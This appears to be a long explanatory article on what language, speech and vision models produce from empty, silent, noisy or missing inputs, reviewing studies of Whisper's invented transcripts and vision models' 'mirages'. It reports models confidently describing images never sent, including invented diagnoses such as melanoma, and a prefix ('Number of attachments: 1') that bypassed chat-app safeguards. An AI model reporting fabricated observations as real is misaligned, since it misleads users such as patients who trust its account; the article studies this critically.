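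where g_k is the share of questions whose right answer is option k and m_k is the share for which the model chose it. On social science questions the bias was only 0.038 before the correction and 0.386 after it. The model had a strong preference among the letters when the question was "N/A", but almost none when the question was real. The chat version of the same model lost at most 1.7 points on these exams.

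### Do empty prompts reveal a prior?

*What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), Together AI's summary of a study by Kwon and Zou, who both work there, describes the outputs as a glimpse of a model's "learned generative prior" before alignment and prompting take over. In statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence and updated as evidence arrives. The texts reveal such a prior only if the prompts are neutral, the sampling is faithful, and the same preferences still operate when a prompt has content.

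The prompts had some influence on the topics. Calls to reason, conversational openings and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming, while openings of research papers led to more medicine and biology. When Kwon and Zou split the prompts at random into two halves, the topics barely changed, but each half contained three prompts of every style, so this shows only that the exact wording matters little within a style. The 27.1% for programming is an average over six equally represented styles, and a different mix would give a different figure. The comparison between model families is more reliable because all of them received the same prompts.

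The texts also came from aligned models. Leaving out the template removes some tokens from the input, but the weights still reflect the model's training as an assistant. The polite phrases in the loops of GPT-OSS and Qwen are probably a trace of that training. Finding out what the models preferred before it would require sampling their base versions.

Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 also distorts the result more than it may seem. If the discarded tokens held exactly 10% of the probability at every step, only about 3 in 100,000 100-token texts sampled without the filter would contain none of them. In practice, the discarded tokens often hold less, because many tokens are easy to predict. But the filter always makes rare continuations less likely, so it may well exaggerate how often the most common topics appear.

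The evidence is most mixed on whether a model's default tendencies still affect its answers when the prompt has content. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that they do, because subtracting a tendency measured on "N/A" improved answers about real reviews. Bhatt and Ivanova's exam questions are a clear counterexample. They also found that tendencies measured on real questions seldom carry over to other prompt formats, models or datasets. A correction worked out for one prompt format kept at least 80% of its benefit in another format in only 10.4% of cases. The figure was also 10.4% between models of one family, and 21.9% between datasets. Kwon and Zou caution that a model's preferences do not reliably indicate its ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests.

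A method from psychology avoids empty inputs by asking a chain of questions in which each answer helps to set the next. Zhu and Griffiths used it with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In their illustration, the model first predicts that a 20-year-old man will live to 65. A computer then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and asks about a man of that age. The model answers 78, the computer picks an age between 1 and 78, and so on. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity.

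The chain approaches the prior if the model draws its answers from the distribution

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h),

where h is the lifespan, d is the man's current age, p(h) is the prior, and p(d | h) is the chance of meeting him at that age. Suppose that h already follows the prior. The computer draws d from p(d | h), so h and d together follow their joint distribution. Drawing a new h from p(h | d) keeps it that way, so the new h follows the prior as well. Given enough rounds, the influence of the first question fades.

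This relies on GPT-4 reasoning like a Bayesian, using the experimenters' model of how the ages arise, and answering with a random draw rather than its best guess. If it always gave its best guess, the answers would cluster and the prior would look too narrow. This might partly explain why Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than people's.

An advantage of their approach is that they tested whether the result predicts other answers. In one task, GPT-4 used the number of DNA fragments in which a gene was active to judge how strongly a protein affects that gene. They used the prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's judgments for other numbers of fragments, and compared this with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that activate the gene, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, against 0.85 for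 the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress it, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger than with the uniform prior. The prior from the chains therefore had some predictive value, but not much more than the uniform prior.

Researchers could run a similar test on the topics that models choose from neutral prompts. If GPT-OSS has a prior that favours programming, it should interpret an ambiguous question about pythons as a question about the programming language more often than Llama does. Kwon and Zou did not test this, so their percentages only describe what the models write after 36 particular openings. It is not yet known how much the same preferences affect answers to real questions.

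## Words produced from silence, noise and garbled text

A language model that starts writing about Python after an empty prompt has made no mistake, because nobody asked for anything in particular. But a speech recogniser should produce an empty transcript from a recording without speech, so any text it invents is easy to count. Most of these counts concern Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022.

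### How Whisper turns sound into text

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the transcripts that accompanied it (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper's encoder turns 30 seconds of sound at a time into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time. The decoder is a language model that also receives the encoder's output, so each word depends on both the sound and the words before it.

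A speech recognition decoder predicts each word largely from the audio when someone speaks clearly, but mostly from the preceding words when nobody speaks. After "thanks for", it can predict "watching" without any sound.

The first words depend on which captions accompanied similar audio in training. Many online videos end with music and a sign-off, and Radford and colleagues found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of sync with the audio. If a caption such as "thanks for watching" fell on a few seconds of music, the decoder learned to write it there. This is an inference from the training data, but Radford and colleagues observed a similar effect in early versions of Whisper, which output a name for the speaker, almost always the wrong one, because many training transcripts included speakers' names. A short round of extra training on transcripts without these names stopped this.

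Whisper's decoder, which writes the transcript, can also signal silence. Its training data included some segments without speech, for which it learned to output a special no-speech token. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) explains that the software, by default, discards the text if this token's probability is above 0.6.

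A type of speech recogniser called CTC handles silence more directly than Whisper. It labels each short slice of sound with either a piece of a word or a "blank" symbol, so every pause in ordinary speech trains it to output nothing. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, gave 8,732 short clips of city noise to a CTC model and to the large-v3 version of Whisper. The CTC model wrote something for 13.52% of the clips, and Whisper for 99.97%. The two models also had different training data, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

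### Invented sentences in interviews

Recordings of speech also contain pauses. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, tend to pause for longer. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. Of these, 5,335 came from speakers with aphasia and the rest from a control group.

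They ran the segments through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for cases where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, and checked these by hand. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", for example, the April transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript described dipping sticks in egg wash.

Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the search missed any invention that was the same in both transcriptions, and stock phrases are the most likely to repeat. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% phrases typical of video presenters, thanks to an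 audience or links to websites. One transcript of a person retelling Cinderella ended with "Thank you for watching!"

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment contained no voice for speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without). In the researchers' regression, which also accounted for aphasia and the number of words, the coefficient for the silent share was 0.951. Raising that share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28.

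When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still led to invented text. Some decline was likely because they had picked segments that failed at least once, and failures varied between runs. But in April and May these segments had failed in 312 of 374 runs, or 83%, so selection alone doesn't explain the fall to 6%. The researchers attribute the improvement to a November update to Whisper.

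They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. This comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen the segments based on its failures. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared the six services on 6,185 longer segments not chosen this way, and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia, but checked only some of the files by hand. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they are weak evidence about the services' current models.

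### Sounds with no speech at all

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. Most were YouTube clips from the AudioSet collection, and the rest were other recorded sounds, artificial noise and pure silence. The researchers had removed all files whose tags mentioned voices or music. Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

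The ten most common outputs made up just over half of the total, including "thank you" at 24.76% and "thanks for watching" at 10.32%. Credits such as "subtitles by the amara org community" also appeared. These phrases form a default distribution, like the topics that language models choose after neutral prompts, and they clearly come from video captions.

Whisper's output for audio without speech varies with the length of the clip. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to set lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. At one and 30 seconds, about 84% of the outputs were among the 30 most common phrases. At every length, fewer than a third of the outputs matched what Whisper had written for the original file, so the sound had limited influence on the words.

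The sound does have some influence on the words, however. Animal noises often led to "meow" or "woof", and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that Whisper wrote "dog" several times for a barking dog. This correctly describes the sound, but it is not a correct transcript because nobody said "dog". For a crowing rooster, Whisper wrote "i'm the best", which is wrong both as a description and as a transcript.

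Published rates for the same model differ widely, partly because researchers count differently. Wang and colleagues got 99.97% on the city noises by counting any output at all, apparently without the no-speech filter. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got 76.08% on the same collection by counting only text that passed the filter. If the two set-ups were otherwise alike, the filter caught only about a quarter of the clips. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and produced some output, if only a full stop, for all 42.

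The choice of recordings matters even more. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where large-v3 either got stuck in a loop or wrote words although a separate detector found no voice. In AudioSet, 54.70% of clips qualified. In GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts, only 0.41% did, because its makers had cut the recordings to the parts with speech, and the problem is hard to detect in test sets prepared that way.

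### Filters and the speech they remove

The usual remedies leave Whisper unchanged and filter what goes in or comes out. Barański and colleagues tested both on short recordings of speech with other sounds added before or after. They measured the word error rate,

WER = (S + I + D) / N,

where S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Because inserted words count, the rate can exceed 100%. Without any filter it was 104.8%, so Whisper made more errors than there were words. Removing the silent parts first with a voice detector called Silero lowered it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and common invented phrases afterwards lowered it to 17.1%, and combining the two lowered it to 6.5%.

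The phrase list can't include everything that Whisper invents. Barański and colleagues left out phrases that are common in English because people actually say them, so the most frequent invention, "thank you", stays in the transcript. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own list from one set of sounds, and it reduced the rate on the city noises only from 76.08% to 75.41%. Voice detectors work better but also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which Silero correctly classified only 61% of environmental sound clips.

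Wang and colleagues changed Whisper itself. Its decoder has 32 layers, each with 20 attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier information affects the next token. Switching off the heads numbered 1, 6 and 11 reduced the share of city noises that led to text from 99.97% to 24.10%. The researchers then trained only these heads, in every layer, on noise paired with empty transcripts. This lowered the share to 15.51%, while the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Training the whole decoder on the same noise lowered the share to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100% because the decoder no longer produced text for speech either.

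Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change the decoder's internal numbers without any training. They compare these numbers for noises that lead to invented text with those for noises that don't, and find the few directions in which the two groups differ most. While Whisper runs, they remove the part of its hidden state h that lies along those directions:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B,

where the rows of B are the directions and α sets the strength. They apply this only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. The change raises that probability for noise, so Whisper's own filter catches more. On the city noises, the rate fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. But the filter also rejected 2.86% of clear audiobook recordings, up from 0.04%, and the word error rate on these rose from 4.06% to 6.17%. A voice detector with the same version of Whisper rejected no real speech and had a word error rate of 2.67%, though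 it let slightly more noise through.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a simple linear rule can use the encoder's output to predict whether invented text will follow, before the decoder writes its first word. Steering the encoder's output away from the features linked to invented text reduced the rate of such text for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%.

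Zolkepli argues that training on silence alone teaches a model to write less, not to detect silence. The evidence includes a version of Whisper that a Malaysian group had trained partly on sounds without speech. To test how well models transcribe real speech, Zolkepli used synthetic voices to read out phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", which a model should write when someone says them. Zolkepli also trained new versions of large-v3 on both silence and noise with empty transcripts and spoken stock phrases with correct transcripts.

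| Model | Words on room tone | Words on real clips without a voice | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Malaysian version | 16.7% | 8.5% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The 99.9% figure is high because Zolkepli specifically collected clips for which large-v3 wrote words. The Malaysian version writes words for far fewer of these clips, but it misses most phrases that people actually speak.

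To isolate the effect of the spoken phrases, Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the phrases. Adding them improved recovery in 32 pairs and reduced invented words on the real clips in 31. The best version seems to belong to one of the two pairs in which invented words did not decrease. Its counterpart, trained with the same settings but without the phrases, wrote words for only 15.0% of the real clips, though it recovered just 51.1% of the phrases. The best version also makes more errors than large-v3 on ordinary speech. Its word error rate on English audiobooks is 4.1%, compared with 3.5% for large-v3, and its average character error rate over 58 languages is 39.8%, compared with 30.5%.

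Newer recognisers, which often use a large language model as the decoder, also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system, which is trained to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%. The other models seem to have been fine-tuned before the test, so the released versions may behave differently.

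### Translation of meaningless strings

Machine translation showed the same weakness earlier. In July 2018, the news site Motherboard reported that Google Translate, when set to translate from Maori, had turned "dog" typed about 20 times into a passage about the end times and the return of Jesus. Like Whisper, a neural translation system has an encoder for the input and a decoder that works like a language model. When the input contains little to translate, the decoder can still fluently continue the text it has already produced.

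Lee and colleagues studied the effect systematically in 2018 and found that inserting a single extra word into an ordinary sentence could produce a fluent translation unrelated to the original. The altered sentences still had content, so the failure did not require an empty input. Training on sentences altered in this way made the failure less common.

In 2021, Raunak and colleagues traced these failures to the training data. Small changes to sentences a system had memorised were especially likely to result in unrelated translations. When the researchers added mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, the systems produced made-up text more often. This supports the explanation of Whisper's sign-offs, because a caption over a few seconds of music is also a mismatched pair.

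### Gibberish sent to language models

A chat model has more options than a translator. It can ask what the user meant by a meaningless message, guess what they wanted, or invent a meaning. Guessing is sometimes justified, because Duan and colleagues' garbled strings contained enough information for GPT-4o to answer most questions about them.

A model can also ignore the gibberish if something else in the prompt makes sense. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Prompts* using system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's question. They had a language model write prompts unrelated to the task, kept the ones that led to the most correct answers, and had the model vary those over several rounds. In one experiment, the prompts consisted mostly of digits, punctuation and strings of consonants, plus a short English instruction about the format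 of the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The second column gives the best result from seven standard prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Best standard prompt | Irrelevant English | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
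| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

Gibberish clearly beat the standard prompts only for the largest model. Batorski and colleagues conclude that a prompt's structure can change a model's behaviour even if its words mean nothing. But part of the gain may simply come from how the answers were formatted. With some standard prompts, the same model answered only about half of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems correctly, which is surprisingly low for its size. Those prompts may have led to replies that didn't end with an answer in the expected form, while the gibberish prompts kept an instruction about that form.

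In a search for prompts that made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A, gibberish succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for irrelevant English. The models always had a real question to answer, so these results don't show how they would reply to gibberish alone.

Models sometimes invent a request when they can't read the real one. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026), a safety test of five small open models, found that some said they had decoded a text, then answered a harmless request that nobody had made. The text did have a meaning, so it was empty only for models that couldn't decode it. Maddula counted these replies in the same category as statements that the text was illegible, so the totals don't show how often each occurred.

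## Descriptions of images that were blank or never sent

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can make up both the picture and the answer when no picture is sent. Unlike a speech recogniser, they can also reply that no picture arrived. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues measured how often the leading models of the time failed to say this, and how well they scored on tests of visual understanding without the images.

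### Hallucinations, mirages and open guesses

In a hallucination, the model receives a real picture and gets part of it wrong. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests for such errors by removing an essential part of a picture and asking whether that part is visible. Nine models answered correctly for 94.2% to 99.8% of the unedited pictures. Their average accuracy across edited and unedited pictures was 67.9% to 83.6%, so the weakest model noticed that the part was missing about 40% of the time and the strongest about 70%. Human annotators noticed 97.6% of the time. When the models were wrong about an edited picture, they called the missing part clearly visible more often than hard to see.

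In a mirage, a model answers as if it had been given a picture when it had not. Asadi and colleagues asked two models to identify the tissue on a microscope slide without attaching a slide. GPT-5 named kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue. A mirage differs from a hallucination, in which the model does have a picture but adds a false detail. An answer given without a picture is still a mirage if it happens to be right.

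In an open guess, the model says that the image is missing but still gives the most likely answer, so the user knows what the answer is based on. For example, when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, it chose an option by reasoning from the wording of the question.

A black picture falls between these categories. The model did receive an image, so an invented description of it is strictly a hallucination, but Ahmed and colleagues count it as a mirage because the image contains nothing relevant. *Mirage Probes* extends the term to replies about real pictures, which it labels by comparing them with what the model writes when the picture is absent. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, object that the two answers can match by chance, because a model that reads a scan correctly might also have guessed correctly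 without it.

### The Phantom-0 questions

Asadi and colleagues' main test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent the questions without pictures and, in most cases, without further instructions. The questions are open-ended, so a model could reply that it had no image. A few, such as one about the phase of the moon, could also pass for general questions, so they added an instruction to answer those based on the image.

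GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and every reply that did neither counted as a mirage. Nobody checked whether those replies described a picture, so the mirage rate would include any confident reply that described nothing. It would also leave out an invented description that contained a word like "probably".

All the frontier models tested had average mirage rates above 60%. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a course page about the study, lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Mirages were common, but the figures hardly establish a ranking, because with 200 questions chance can shift each one by about five points either way. In a category of ten questions, one reply changes the rate by ten points.

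The rates rose further when Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction common in evaluations. Most models then produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The instruction is meant to keep answers close to the picture, but it also gives the model another hint that there is a picture, even when none was sent.

Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat apps than when the researchers used the same models through the programming interface. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have safeguards. If so, the safeguards are easy to bypass, because starting the message with "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' rates to similar levels. A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt and the type of access as well as the model. This may partly explain why Vohra, who also used different questions and classified replies differently,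 found invented diagnoses in only 18% of replies to medical questions without images.

The invented details varied widely. When asked to identify a celestial object, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro described a newspaper as Spanish-language, but as Chinese-language on a lower reasoning setting. It also reported 98 people in a crowd. These questions give almost no clue to the answer, so the details must have come from the models' defaults.

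### Imagined scans and disease

Asadi and colleagues measured one of these defaults by sending Gemini 3 Pro the same medical request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. The request asked for a description and a final diagnosis. It also falsely stated that one image was attached, to imitate the information that software sends with real images.

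"Normal" and no diagnosis at all were both among the most common results, but diseases taken together were considerably more common than "normal". They included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. A user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

Asadi and colleagues call this a bias towards pathology, but they don't compare the diagnoses with how common each disease is among patients who have such images taken. Doctors usually order a pathology slide because they already suspect a disease, so a high share of disease might be realistic for slides. It would be less realistic for photographs of moles, most of which are harmless. The request may have contributed too, since it asked for a diagnosis and gave no symptoms or history. The results are only a sample of one model's default answers to one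 wording of the request. GPT-5's normal chest X-ray report shows that a mirage can also be falsely reassuring.

### Does the question excuse the answer?

One objection is that these questions presuppose a picture. Asking which fracture is visible in an X-ray implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture, and people usually accept such assumptions in conversation. Similarly, a student whose exam paper is missing a figure may tick the most likely answer, and nobody would conclude that the student hallucinated the figure. On this view, a model that goes along with the question is being cooperative.

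Asadi and colleagues reply that a model whose answers depend on the image should decline to answer when the image is missing and ask for it. This matters most when an upload has failed and the user believes the image arrived, because only the assistant can correct the mistake.

The objection is strongest for multiple-choice tests whose instructions require an answer. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the question matters. They removed the images from ten sets of questions and gave the questions to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, the models almost never pointed out that the image was missing. On TextVQA, which mostly asks open-ended questions about writing in photographs, they pointed it out in 49% of replies, gave an answer in 33%, and returned nothing in the rest.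 Most of the empty replies in the study came from GPT-5.5, which returned nothing for 79% of the questions, perhaps because the researchers capped its replies at 128 tokens.

The objection is weaker for Phantom-0, where the models were free to say anything. Accepting that an X-ray exists might justify a general answer, such as which fractures chest X-rays most often show, but it doesn't justify reporting the X-ray's details as observations.

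### Benchmark scores without the pictures

If models answer questions about absent pictures, some of their answers will be right. Asadi and colleagues therefore gave six benchmarks to four models with and without the images, and defined the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models, without and then with images. The figures without images come from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report for a later step of their study.

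| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

The mirage scores implied by these nine pairs average about 63%, and the lowest is 47%, for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for instance, accuracy was 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

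Lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions in this test, so random guessing gets half of them right. A model with 75% accuracy when it has the images would get a mirage score of 67% if it only guessed without them. Subtracting the guessing rate from the accuracies with and without images corrects for this. On MicroVQA, the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. Both corrected scores are still far above zero, so the text of the questions does help the models, but less than the original scores suggest.

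### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model that cannot take images. They used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On questions that the benchmark's developers had kept private, the model outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before this training.

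The comparison favoured the small model, because it had been trained on questions from the same source and the radiologists had not. It could have learned which findings the correct options tend to mention and how the wrong options differ in style. This would not help diagnose a new patient, since the doctor has no list of four options to choose from. The result is weak evidence of diagnostic ability, but it shows that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without being able to read X-rays.

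The special training doesn't explain everything. Ahmed and colleagues' five models had no such training, yet they averaged 61% on ReXVQA questions without images and 74% with them. Guessing gives about 25%. The wording of the questions must therefore contain substantial clues to the answers, even for a model that was not trained on the benchmark.

### Assuming an image or being told to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 this way, which they call guess mode, and also sent it the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing, which they call mirage mode. Accuracy was higher in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about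 once in 1,000 times.

They interpret this as evidence that models work in two modes. In guess mode, the model reasons cautiously from the question. In mirage mode, it behaves as if it had an image and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise leaves unused. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that models learn regularities of particular benchmarks in training.

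But there are simpler explanations. The added text not only announced that the image had been removed but also asked for a best guess and a written reason. The request for a guess may lead the model to reason less before it answers. The text also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer based on the image, and contradictory instructions can lower accuracy by themselves. Some replies may have hedged or declined without choosing an option, which would count as wrong.

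Describing an imaginary picture could also help a model reason. If a question mentions a patient's age and symptoms, working out what such a patient's scan would typically show may lead to the right diagnosis. Ordinary medical knowledge would then explain the advantage of mirage mode, without any hidden patterns.

Testing the three changes separately could narrow this down. Researchers could tell the model that the image is missing without asking it to guess, or ask it to guess without mentioning the image. Asadi and colleagues made all three changes at once, and only for GPT-5.1, so the experiment can't establish two distinct modes of reasoning. Their practical conclusion holds whichever explanation is right. Asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image, so benchmark developers who rely on this check will keep questions they meant to remove.

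### Testing the B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for existing benchmarks. It runs every model in a comparison without images, removes each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compares the models with images on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about three quarters of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Removed | Expected from random guessing | GPT-5.1 before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro before and after | Gemini 3 Pro before and after |
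|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 48.8% | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 48.8% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 57.8% | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

The third column shows why the large share removed is weak evidence of flawed questions. If n models guess independently among k options, the filter removes

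1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

of the questions on average. With three models and five options this is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, even if no question contains any clue. Adding models makes it worse, since ten guessers would remove 89%.

Ahmed and colleagues checked the rule with their own five models. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 86.2% of the yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would have produced 69.9% and 96.9%. The models' rates can be lower than those for guessing because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. These counts therefore can't distinguish questions that can be answered from the text alone from questions that a model guessed correctly.

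The overlap between the models supports the same conclusion. Suppose every model could infer the answers to the same 25% of MicroVQA questions from the questions themselves, and guessed the rest. Each model would then get 40% right, which is close to the real average, and the filter would remove about 62% of the questions. It removed 77%, close to the 79% expected if the three models' successes were unrelated. The models were therefore mostly right about different questions on this benchmark, and a second run or another set of models might well remove a different set. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where the filter would have removed 82% and 85% of the questions if their successes were unrelated.

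The scores after filtering are also hard to interpret, because the filter keeps only questions that the models have already got wrong. If a model gets the answer from the image for half of the questions and otherwise relies on a hunch that is right one time in five, it scores 60% on the full benchmark. The filter removes every question on which the hunch was right, so the score drops to 50%, even though the questions contained no clues and the model's vision hasn't changed.

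On MicroVQA the drop was much larger. GPT-5.1 got 37 of the remaining 240 questions right (15.4%), while random guessing would average 48. GPT-5.1 probably often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image, and questions that three models got wrong may also be harder. The 15.4% score therefore doesn't represent the model's true visual ability.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute and recommend the method for comparing models. They stress that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. But in both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and the gap between them after filtering was small enough that it could easily be due to chance (about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro).

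Several findings survive these checks because they don't depend on the filter. Each model's accuracy without images was well above the guessing rate on all three benchmarks. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest accuracy on MicroVQA, gave 335 correct answers, while random guessing would give about 208. The text-only model's success on ReXVQA also stands. Ahmed and colleagues found that 17.5% of open-ended questions, which offer no options to guess from, could be answered without the image by at least one of five models. The share was 33% for questions about infographics and 8% for questions about scanned documents. Infographics often present public facts that a model may have learned in training, while the contents of a particular letter or invoice are much harder to predict.

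### Black, noisy and wrong pictures

A picture can also arrive and be useless. Ahmed and colleagues sent 500 questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of unsuitable picture. They used two automatic judges. One works like Asadi and colleagues' judge and reads only the reply. The other also receives a caption of the picture, so it can recognise a reply that correctly describes a wrong picture. The table shows the share of replies that each judge counted as mirages:

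| Picture sent | Judge reads only the reply | Judge also has a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| White | 73.2% | not tested |
| Grey | 74.6% | not tested |
| Random noise | 73.6% | not tested |
| Wrong picture of the right kind | 79.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrong picture of another kind | 70.6% | 24.6% |

Changing the colour of a blank picture made no clear difference to the model's answers, and neither did replacing the picture with noise. This is probably because the model answered mostly from the question, which was the same each time. Density models and classifiers, by contrast, often respond very differently to blanks and noise. The finding about answers comes from only one model, which is now old.

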